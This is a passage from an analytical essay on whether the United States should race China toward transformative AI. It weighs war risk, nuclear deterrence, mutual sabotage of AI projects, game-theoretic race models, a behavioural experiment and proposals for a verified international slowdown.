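|---|---|---|
| The welfare of people alive today | 90 | 24% |
| Rights and democracy for their own sake | 40 | 66% |
| The very long run, if liberal societies reflect much better | 50 | 58% |
| The very long run, if all governments reflect badly | 95 | 19% |

Someone who cares mostly about people alive today should usually give more weight to the risk of catastrophe than to who wins, because a catastrophe would kill Americans and Chinese alike, while without one most people would live tolerably under either government. A Uyghur or a Taiwanese democrat could reasonably disagree. Someone who values democracy for its own sake also has to decide how much it matters that more than 95% of people live outside the United States and would have no vote in a world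 it ran.

People who care most about the very long run can end up almost anywhere in the table, depending on whether they agree with Delaney or niplav about how much a government affects moral progress. The formula may not work for people who mainly want to prevent extreme suffering, because for them extinction is not the worst outcome. niplav is only 75% confident that extinction would be really bad.

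Someone unsure which of these views is right could average them. Weighting the four rows equally puts a PRC-led future at about 69, and racing is then better if its p(doom) is below 42%. But averaging assumes that a point of value matters equally on every view, and someone thinking about trillions of future lives would say far more is at stake in the two long-run rows.

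## Whether racing raises the risk of war

niplav's model does not include war. A state that expected to lose the race might attack before its rival finished, and a war between two nuclear powers would be a catastrophe even if nobody built TAI. A modest increase in the risk of war could cancel racing's advantage of about 0.03.

### How a race could lead to war

Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up military AI, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis and tempt them to hand decisions to machines. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a weaker state that was losing ground might automate its retaliation anyway. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. An AI adviser could be calmer than a frightened president, but it could also miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy could trick it. Rendall and colleagues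 cite the argument that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

A race also makes it harder to tell who is stronger. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it is running. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already hacked its weapons. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains why this matters, using a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys things that both sides want, so they should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville, Weakville does better to hand over 80% of what is in dispute than to fight. But if Weakville thinks its chances are even, it may reject any terms that Strongland would accept.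 Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can simply trust the other's claims.

A commitment problem can lead states to war even when they agree about who is stronger, if one of them expects the other to become unbeatable. The United States could sincerely promise to leave the PRC alone after building superintelligence, but a later president could break that promise if nobody could punish the United States for it. The PRC might therefore prefer to fight while it still had a chance, even though both states would be better off if the promise held.

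An invented example shows when this fear would be enough to motivate an attack. Two states divide 100 points of power and wealth, and peace currently gives the PRC 50. If the PRC attacked now, it would have a 50% chance of winning all 100 points but would lose 20 to the war either way, so attacking is worth 30 points on average. If it waited and the United States gained a decisive advantage, the PRC would keep only 5.

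| Chance that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage | Value to the PRC of waiting | Value of attacking, if war costs 20 | Value of attacking, if war costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.5 | 30 | −10 |
| 50% | 27.5 | 30 | −10 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 30 | −10 |

If the PRC counts war as a loss of 20, it attacks once it puts its chance of ending up dominated above 44%. Delaney thinks the chance is above 50%, while a commenter on his essay who had studied the question put it below 10%. But if the PRC counts a nuclear exchange as a loss of 60, it does better to wait even if it is certain to end up dominated. Leaders who expected to be overthrown or killed under domination might count it as a loss of more than 60.

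Karl Mueller argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that whether China would attack depends on what its leaders believe about superintelligence. He adds that they may not want to attack. If they expect to copy American advances and use them better, bombing American laboratories would destroy the research they hope to steal.

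Rendall and colleagues also have doubts about preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They say the early stages of this self-improvement may already have begun, since AI agents now do much of the work of engineering AI. If so, fewer politicians will be able to dismiss superintelligence.

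A conflict over Taiwan is a more familiar danger. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the PRC claims the island. A race would raise the stakes in any crisis there, and once fighting had started, attacks on data centres would seem less extreme.

### Whether a large lead would prevent it

Supporters of racing can reply that a large and visible American lead would deter the PRC from attacking, because it would know it was likely to lose. Delaney considers this argument in his essay on a CCP-dominated future and calls the overall effect of a lead on the risk of war "murky". He suggests that a laggard in a close race might also stay peaceful, because it could still hope to catch up by ordinary means, whereas a state far behind might become desperate, or refuse a lopsided bargain to avoid losing face.

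Timing weakens the case for deterrence. China's chance of winning a war depends on the weapons each side has now, but its fear depends on what the United States will have in a few years. An American lead in AI therefore makes waiting look more dangerous to China before it makes China less likely to win. The dangerous period lasts until the United States has turned its better AI into better weapons, which takes factories, testing and training. Rendall and colleagues make a related objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, which they say has to assume that the United States can reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and can then either intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

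Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that a faster race could make war less likely by shortening the period before AGI. She thinks this period is the most dangerous, when neither state knows what the other can do. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI might later help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

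Her argument depends on rivals being able to follow each other's progress through published test results and computing power use. Racing states would have reasons to hide both. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so even a faster race on her schedule might be slower than the one many AI companies expect. Her chapter is better evidence for openness than for speed. Miles Brundage, who wrote the next chapter, thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners and crises arrive faster than governments can handle them.

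### Whether AI could defeat nuclear weapons

People who fear that superintelligence would make a rival unbeatable assume that it would overcome nuclear deterrence. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that it would. A much weaker state can still be too dangerous to invade if it can destroy some of its enemy's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

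To escape this threat, a state would need a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and randomise its attack routes. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the rival could send bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into cities in advance.

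If Fearon is right, neither country could gain the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner fears and that makes the commitment problem so severe. The PRC would then have less reason to attack a leading United States, and the United States would have less reason to race.

Fearon allows that war could still happen. AI could make a first strike somewhat more promising, and the threatened state might respond by building more weapons or controlling them in riskier ways. In an intense crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction won by whichever side will accept the greater risk of nuclear war. In a fight over Taiwan, the side that was losing with conventional weapons could still respond by raising that risk.

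Rendall and colleagues accept that countermeasures might work, but point out that a mistaken fear of a first strike can make states just as quick to attack as a justified one. They also doubt that anyone can know the limits of superintelligence, and compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. Fearon's reasoning seems strongest for the first few years after a breakthrough, when ordinary factories would still have to build new weapons and ordinary armies would have to deploy them. A frightened rival would have to decide whether to attack during those same years.

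### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A rival could also sabotage the project without starting a full war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, others have reason to stop it, because they would be in danger whether it controlled its superintelligence or lost control of it. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and go as far as destroying data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. On their account, a race tends either to fail, because the racing state gives in to threats and sabotage, or to escalate, because it fights back.

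Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three premises and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| The PRC expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| The PRC then attacks American AI and delays it by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

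Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM stops the United States from developing superintelligence alone. He acknowledges that the premises affect one another. For example, the PRC is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate fiercely.

Critics say that MAIM lacks what makes nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, whereas AI improves gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also concludes that the current proposal fails the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state could draw the line at fully automated AI research. They add that vague lines can deter too. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and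 nobody has tested how devastating it would have to be. Small attacks could also show a rival where the line is, though the rival might misread one as the start of a war.

Iskander Rehman and two other RAND researchers also object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still force the state to spend money on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. This is a weaker claim than that MAIM prevents races. They also respond to the complaint that poor intelligence could lead to a mistaken attack, saying that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, which is also an argument against racing.

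MAIM also conflicts with protecting an American lead. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable to rivals, and they warn against defences that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But if the PRC can sabotage a data centre, it may also be able to steal a finished model from it. If the United States started building defences strong enough to stop the theft, the PRC might attack before they were ready.

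### Adding war to the estimate

War enters the estimate as one more term, which the estimator subtracts from the expected value of racing. With invented inputs:

```
Loss from war = extra probability of war x value the war would destroy
              = 0.03 x 0.40 = 0.012
```

The extra probability is the chance of a great-power war if the United States races, minus the chance if it holds back. The value a war would destroy is measured on niplav's scale, where racing is worth about 0.755, so a war that destroyed 0.40 would leave a future worth 0.355. On these inputs, the advantage of racing falls from 0.032 to 0.020. The extra probability needed to eliminate that advantage depends on how destructive the war would be.

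| Value the war would destroy | Extra probability of war that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 13% |
| 0.40 | 8% |
| 0.755 (everything) | 4% |

For a full nuclear exchange, someone who thinks mainly about people alive today should choose a figure near the bottom of the table, while someone more concerned with the very long run might choose one near the top, if survivors would rebuild and eventually do as well as they would have without the war.

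Delaney's probabilities give a rough idea of how likely such a war might be. The chance that the PRC fears disempowerment and attacks, and that the United States then refuses to back down, is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. The chance of war is lower, because many such confrontations would involve only hacking and sabotage. If a quarter of them became great-power wars that each caused a loss of 0.40, the expected loss would be about 0.017, roughly half of racing's advantage. Nearly half of them would have to become such wars to cancel the advantage.

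Delaney's probabilities also allow for a better outcome. In the 25% of cases in which the United States backs down, the two states might negotiate a long joint slowdown. If such a slowdown were worth 0.85, it would add about 0.024 to the value of racing, more than war subtracts in this example. But the slowdown would have to last, and he thinks that depends heavily on whether each state can verify what the other is doing.

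The United States would also risk war by stopping alone. If the PRC continued towards superintelligence, the Americans would fear an unbeatable rival and might attack Chinese data centres. Delaney says the same logic applies with the roles reversed. If war were equally likely whether the United States raced or stopped, the risk of war would give it little reason to choose one over the other. That risk is therefore a weaker argument against racing if the alternative is stopping alone than if both states would slow down, which would give each less reason to strike first.

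## How each side's choice changes the other's

A slowdown is most valuable if both states join it, so an estimate has to include how each would respond to the other. An estimate that treats the PRC's conduct as fixed can miss that the PRC might rush if the US sprints, or might be more cautious if the US shows restraint. Game theory studies such choices, where each player's best move depends on what the other does. Game-theoretic models of an AI race simplify heavily and mostly use assumed numbers, so they are better at showing which assumptions lead to restraint than at predicting whether it will happen.

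### Trading safety for speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from a range that starts at zero, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

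A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. "Enmity" measures how bad the team considers a rival's success, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, capability ranges from 0 to 1, and neither team knows how capable either is. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point. But it also makes disaster one point more likely in the half of cases it would have won anyway, an average loss of half a point. At full safety, the extra chance of winning is worth a whole point, so both teams cut their safety. As safety falls, winning is worth less, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The teams stop cutting at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain equals the loss. This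 is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. The risk of disaster is 50%, although each team would have won just as often if both had stayed fully safe.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two and five teams, with the same range of capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
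|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. A wider range of capability also reduces the risk, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. If the range were four times as wide, the risk for two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1 would fall from 67% to 23%.

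More surprisingly, knowing each other's progress increases the risk. A leader that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. With an enmity of 1 and a capability gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is only 0.1. Inspections that revealed a close race could make it more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Their model leaves this out, because the teams choose only once and can't make agreements.

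How each state behaves in a race depends on the enmity its own government feels. In niplav's model, a PRC-led future after a race is worth 0.80 and a US-led one 0.95, which implies an enmity of only about 0.16. With two fully informed teams, that would give a 15% risk of disaster. An American president or a Chinese leader would probably care much more about who won. Niplav's values are therefore suitable for judging the outcome, but not for predicting how either state will behave.

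### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, people who say the other side will build AGI if theirs doesn't are treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Under the scores Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the possible outcomes, the race becomes a stag hunt, or trust game, if the gains from cooperation are large enough. Each side should then hold back if it expects the other to.

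*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI benefits more than the second. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but acceleration by either country exposes both to extra danger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that being first is worth 100 and being second 40, and that a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of being first. If neither accelerates, each can expect 70. Accelerating alone raises this to 88, a gain of 18, before subtracting anything for the danger.

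| Outcome for one country | If the danger costs 10 | If the danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | 78 | 58 |
| Neither accelerates | 70 | 70 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 40 |
| It holds back alone | 42 | 22 |

If the danger subtracts 10 points, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they end up with 60 points each instead of the 70 they would get if both held back. If the danger subtracts 30 points, they are in a trust game. A country that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too (70 points rather than 58), but one that expects the other to accelerate does better by accelerating. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game when the danger subtracts more than the 18 points a country would otherwise gain by accelerating alone.

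In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, each country has a reason to break an agreement even if it trusts the other completely. In a trust game, a country that trusts the other has no reason to cheat, so only fear or a mistake can end the restraint. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do so. If the loss from the danger were 60 instead of 30, a 30% chance would be enough.

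The two countries also need to agree about the danger. If the United States rated it at 30 and the PRC rated it at 10, the PRC would accelerate no matter what the United States did. The United States would expect this and accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards the same way, and they list this assumption as a limitation of their model.

They also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them has AGI. If both start by holding back, but both accelerate permanently once either does, a country that cheats gains the 18-point advantage only if AGI arrives before the other responds. It faces the danger whenever AGI arrives. If that danger subtracts 10 points, and payoffs before AGI are ignored, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance that AGI arrives within the round is above 56%. So even in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint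 can last while AGI is far off. Detecting cheating faster makes each round shorter, which helps preserve restraint as AGI gets closer.

The model assumes that acceleration changes who builds AGI first but not how soon it arrives. If cheating also brought AGI closer, the other country would have less time to respond, so the threat of a response would deter less. Restraint is also easier to sustain if normal development is more profitable in the meantime than a mutual sprint, for example because it causes fewer accidents.

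*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust game if the usual reasons for racing are correct. Those reasons assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat any army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own government. The paper concludes that both states would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

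In their example of the game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives these payoffs only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will.

That threshold is low because they chose values as far apart as 10 and 2. Many of the dangers they describe come from haste. A state whose rival had stopped could build superintelligence slowly, so it might value being the only builder at much more than 2. Their argument about concentrated power also applies less to the people who make the decision. The end of American democracy would be a disaster for Americans, but a leader who expected to hold the power might welcome it.

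Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the system. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that the PRC will build the system if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, so building is the safer choice. If an agreement reduced the PRC's chance of building below 10%, holding back would be safer.

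States can create trust through a conditional commitment, in which one promises to hold back as long as the other does. In a trust game, a state wants to keep this promise if the other does too, but in a prisoner's dilemma, something has to stop it from breaking the promise. Katzke and Futerman think no promise can bind a state when its survival is at stake, so they rely on verification. They say verification can be far from perfect, because each state needs only enough confidence to make restraint the better choice. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

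### When a state would choose to pause

In the RAND model, a country that holds back alone does not reduce the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the risk depends on how carefully the winner developed its system, so a country that pauses prevents a catastrophe if it still wins.

| Variable | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gap | How far the leading state is ahead |
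| Winner's advantage | How much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (the winner takes everything) |
| Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence | How bad a catastrophe would be, if a safe win is worth 1 |
| Technological uncertainty | How unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, which makes a lead less decisive |

Each state chooses either to pause or to race. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Racing increases a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses. Depending on the variables, the states end up in one of four situations.

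| Situation | What the states do | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | A catastrophe seems too cheap to outweigh the fear of losing, especially in a close race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | A catastrophe seems worse, but neither state wants to pause alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader is confident of winning safely, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake it |
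| Safe harmony | Both pause | A catastrophe seems so bad that racing isn't worthwhile |

Roussel and colleagues' formulas show how bad a catastrophe has to seem. The first row of the next table assumes that the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is 0.1. Each other row changes one assumption.

| Case | Both race if a catastrophe costs less than | Both pause if it costs more than | In between |
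|---|---|---|---|
| States level, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 | Trust |
| Uncertainty doubled to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Trust |
| Winner's advantage cut to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 | Trust |
| Leader has a 90% chance of winning if both act alike | 1.0 | 3.7 | Subversion |

When the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0, so a cost of 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as far below losing safely as winning is above it. On niplav's values, winning is 0.15 above losing and extinction is 0.80 below it, so the cost is about 5.3. If the states were evenly matched and both had these values, they would be in a trust game. But a leader who thought defeat was nearly as bad as extinction would put the cost close to zero and race. An evenly matched rival would then race too, even if it put the cost at 5.3.

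The assumed 15% risk isn't well supported. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for extinction in these surveys is often around 5%, but 38% to 51% of respondents see at least a 10% chance of a disaster that severe. The surveys asked about AI in general, not about the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. Doubling the risk to 30% would lower the first threshold for level states from 1.6 to 0.6 but raise the second from 8.9 to about 21. In the model, a state that takes more risk also moves faster, so a state that paused alone would be more likely to lose. Restraint would then depend on trust over a much wider range.

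The model's assumption that a pause removes all risk also makes pausing more attractive. One of the states still builds superintelligence after the pause, but that superintelligence always remains under control.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are giving more weight to the harm a catastrophe would do, which would make a moratorium more plausible. They cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, and the safety institutes created since November 2023. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and it reveals little about how Chinese leaders would compare a catastrophe with losing the race. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

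### Whether greater danger slows a race

In the models of RAND and Roussel, a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier. In Tan's model (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2026), by contrast, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to go first, because both sides suffer equally whoever causes it.

Suppose a state can deploy its AI now or wait, and if it waits, its rival will deploy. The risk of disaster is 30% either way, winning is worth 100, and losing is worth 0.

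| Cost of a disaster | Deploying now | Waiting | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | −30 | 70 |
| 1,000 | −230 | −300 | 70 |

If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 points, both choices have large expected losses, but deploying is still 70 points better. Tan calls conditions like these the "suicide region", because rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region grows as the disaster gets worse.

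The harm from the danger also cancels out in the RAND example, but only once the other country accelerates. Accelerating is then 18 points better than holding back, whether the danger subtracts 10 points or 30. Tan explains the disagreement in the same way, saying that Abraham and colleagues consider countries that can still choose not to race, whereas he considers a race already under way. If waiting reduced the risk of disaster from 30% to 20%, it would be the better choice whenever the loss from a disaster exceeded 700. Tan's result therefore holds only if waiting neither slows the rival nor makes the outcome safer.

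Tan suggests making developers liable for the harm they cause or having the winner share the prize. Liability is hard to impose on a superpower, so sharing is more relevant to the United States and the PRC. If the loser received 80 instead of 0, the advantage of deploying first in this example would fall from 70 points to 14. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow a race, because they leave the prize as attractive as before. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 are some evidence against this prediction, although most were short and partial.

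In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race if this risk is low and slow down to match safety research if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

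Suppose two firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race, and by 10% a year without any risk if both keep to the pace of safety research. Both are better off keeping to that pace if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 10% a year. They might still race, because each fears that the other will.

Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain. Hidden progress makes it harder, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different result because rivals in their model can't coordinate, so knowing that the race is close makes them reckless. Firms here can respond to what they learn, and when they are trying to slow down together, they need to know each other's progress to catch cheating.

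Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. States could lose more than profits, which should make them more cautious. But the race in the model has no finish line, so a leader that lets its rival catch up loses only some of its profits. If the first state to build TAI could dominate the other, the leader would have much more reason to keep going.

In another model of companies, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three laboratories decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If they race, they get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A shared speed limit that served their joint interests would stretch this to 69 months and lower the risk to about 4%.

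Laboratories race in this model because each wants to win and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest to win closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. This figure depends on which of the two causes is removed first, and averaging over both orders gives 65%. The average falls to 44% if the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%. If only one laboratory adopts the careful pace, its rivals slow down only partway, so most of the benefit is lost.

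If every lab immediately published what it learned about building stronger AI, none could get ahead, and all would slow to a careful pace. Gan acknowledges that real labs would publish late and keep some work private. American labs would also inform foreign rivals, so the United States would lose some of its lead over China unless Chinese labs published just as much.

These figures are illustrations rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, so he partly assumed that the contest matters. He also assumed that a year of ordinary safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. But Greenblatt's newer figures imply that moving from today's conditions to an international agreement with about ten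 years of careful work would reduce the total risk of takeover by 58%. If Greenblatt is closer to the truth, slowing to 69 months would help much less than Gan's model suggests.

### What people did in an experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants raced each other by choosing between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned a higher immediate payoff, but increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

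A player who always chose unsafe development faced a setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A separate test of participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

Among the other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the clearest was that people responded to their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of choosing it too were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

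The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. The increase was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players whose own last choice had been unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm the results.

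The experiment gives some support to conditional restraint, because people were often cautious after the other player had been. But each player could see what the other had just done, whereas governments can hide much of their progress. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when one player's recklessness could ruin both. It also can't show how much safer people would be without a race, because every pair was in one.

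### Whether a one-sided calculation gives the wrong answer

One reader objected that niplav's model leaves out the most important part of the problem. The reader argued that if both governments would prefer AI to develop slowly, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and an ordinary expected-value calculation can favor racing even when both would do better by cooperating.

The objection concerns causal decision theory, under which a player should choose the action with the best consequences while treating the other player's choice as something the action can't affect. In a single prisoner's dilemma, that means defecting. But if the other player is an exact copy who reasons the same way, they will either both cooperate or both defect. Under some rival decision theories, a player should cooperate in that case.

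Suppose a state treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, and thinks the chance that their choices match is the same whichever option it picks. Under the RAND payoffs, with a loss of 10 from the danger, holding back is then better only if that chance is above 78%. Another reader doubted that the United States and China are anywhere near similar enough to match that often. The critic largely accepted this, and said there was little agreed theory for players who are only imperfect copies of each other.

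That second reader also saw no need for an unusual decision theory. The two states will act many times and can respond to each other, so a state that always defects may provoke retaliation. A state that follows causal decision theory can cooperate because doing so affects what its rival does later. It can also make conditional commitments.

The critic replied that this fails if both sides know how many rounds there will be. They will defect in the last round, because nobody can punish them afterwards. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Another participant suggested that uncertainty about when the game ends would solve this. The critic answered that the chance of another round must remain high enough at every later stage. In the RAND example, the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round would have to stay above 44%. If both states knew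 that it would eventually fall below that for good, cooperation could fail from the first round.

Real governments may not reason all the way back from the expected end of cooperation to the present. The argument requires each side to be certain that the other is perfectly rational, and that the other is equally certain of this about them. If Washington believes that Beijing will hold back if the US does, holding back for now can be the better choice, even if both expect cooperation to end eventually.

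Much of this dispute goes away if the states are in a trust game. Each state then does best by holding back if its rival does, even in the last round, so the agreement doesn't have to unravel. Ordinary decision theory allows mutual restraint in this game but doesn't guarantee it.

niplav regretted leaving game theory out but didn't know how to put numbers on it. He worried that a small change in payoffs could reverse the result. In the RAND example, raising the cost of the danger from 17 to 19 is enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game.

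His calculation does include one Chinese reaction, since he assumes a lower p(doom) for the PRC if the United States stops. It can also account for conditional restraint by adding estimates of how likely the PRC is to slow down too, how quickly the United States would notice if it didn't, and how much of its lead the United States would have lost by then.

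## How likely an agreed slowdown is

In most estimates, an agreement that slows both states is worth more than a race, but the value of pursuing one depends on the chance of reaching it. In niplav's model, advocating MAGIC is better than racing if it has more than about a 12% chance of success.

### What MAGIC would require

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes a treaty that could begin with the United States, China and a few supporters, and would promise every other country a chance to join. Members would share what the consortium produced, starting with scientific results such as new medicines. Membership alone wouldn't get a country's researchers into the laboratory, because staff would have to pass security checks. The laboratory might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and stop if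 it couldn't.

The 2023 proposal would limit everyone else's training runs to 10^24 operations but exempt specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip at the time, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about 29 days. Leading developers now have many times that number of chips. Signing would therefore mean that American and Chinese companies give up work they already do, which is much harder than promising not to start something new.

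The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to a slowdown. In its scenario, the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home and later turn those bans into a treaty. Its main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That treaty was easier to sign because companies had substitutes for the chemicals and no government expected the chemicals to decide a war.

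Other designs are less demanding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites plans for a framework convention, a worldwide cap on computing power and a system for certifying countries. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combines such a cap with the MAGIC consortium, which could then do its research without racing anyone.

A joint project could also leave China out. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Such a coalition would be easier to set up than a project led by the United Nations, but less likely to include China, and excluding China could lead to racing or conflict. The coalition might therefore do nothing to slow the US–China race.

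### Whether either side could check

Neither state would slow down for long unless it could verify that the other had too. People can copy an algorithm without leaving a trace, but large training runs need thousands of advanced chips, which inspectors can count. Most proposals, including MAGIC, therefore limit computing power.

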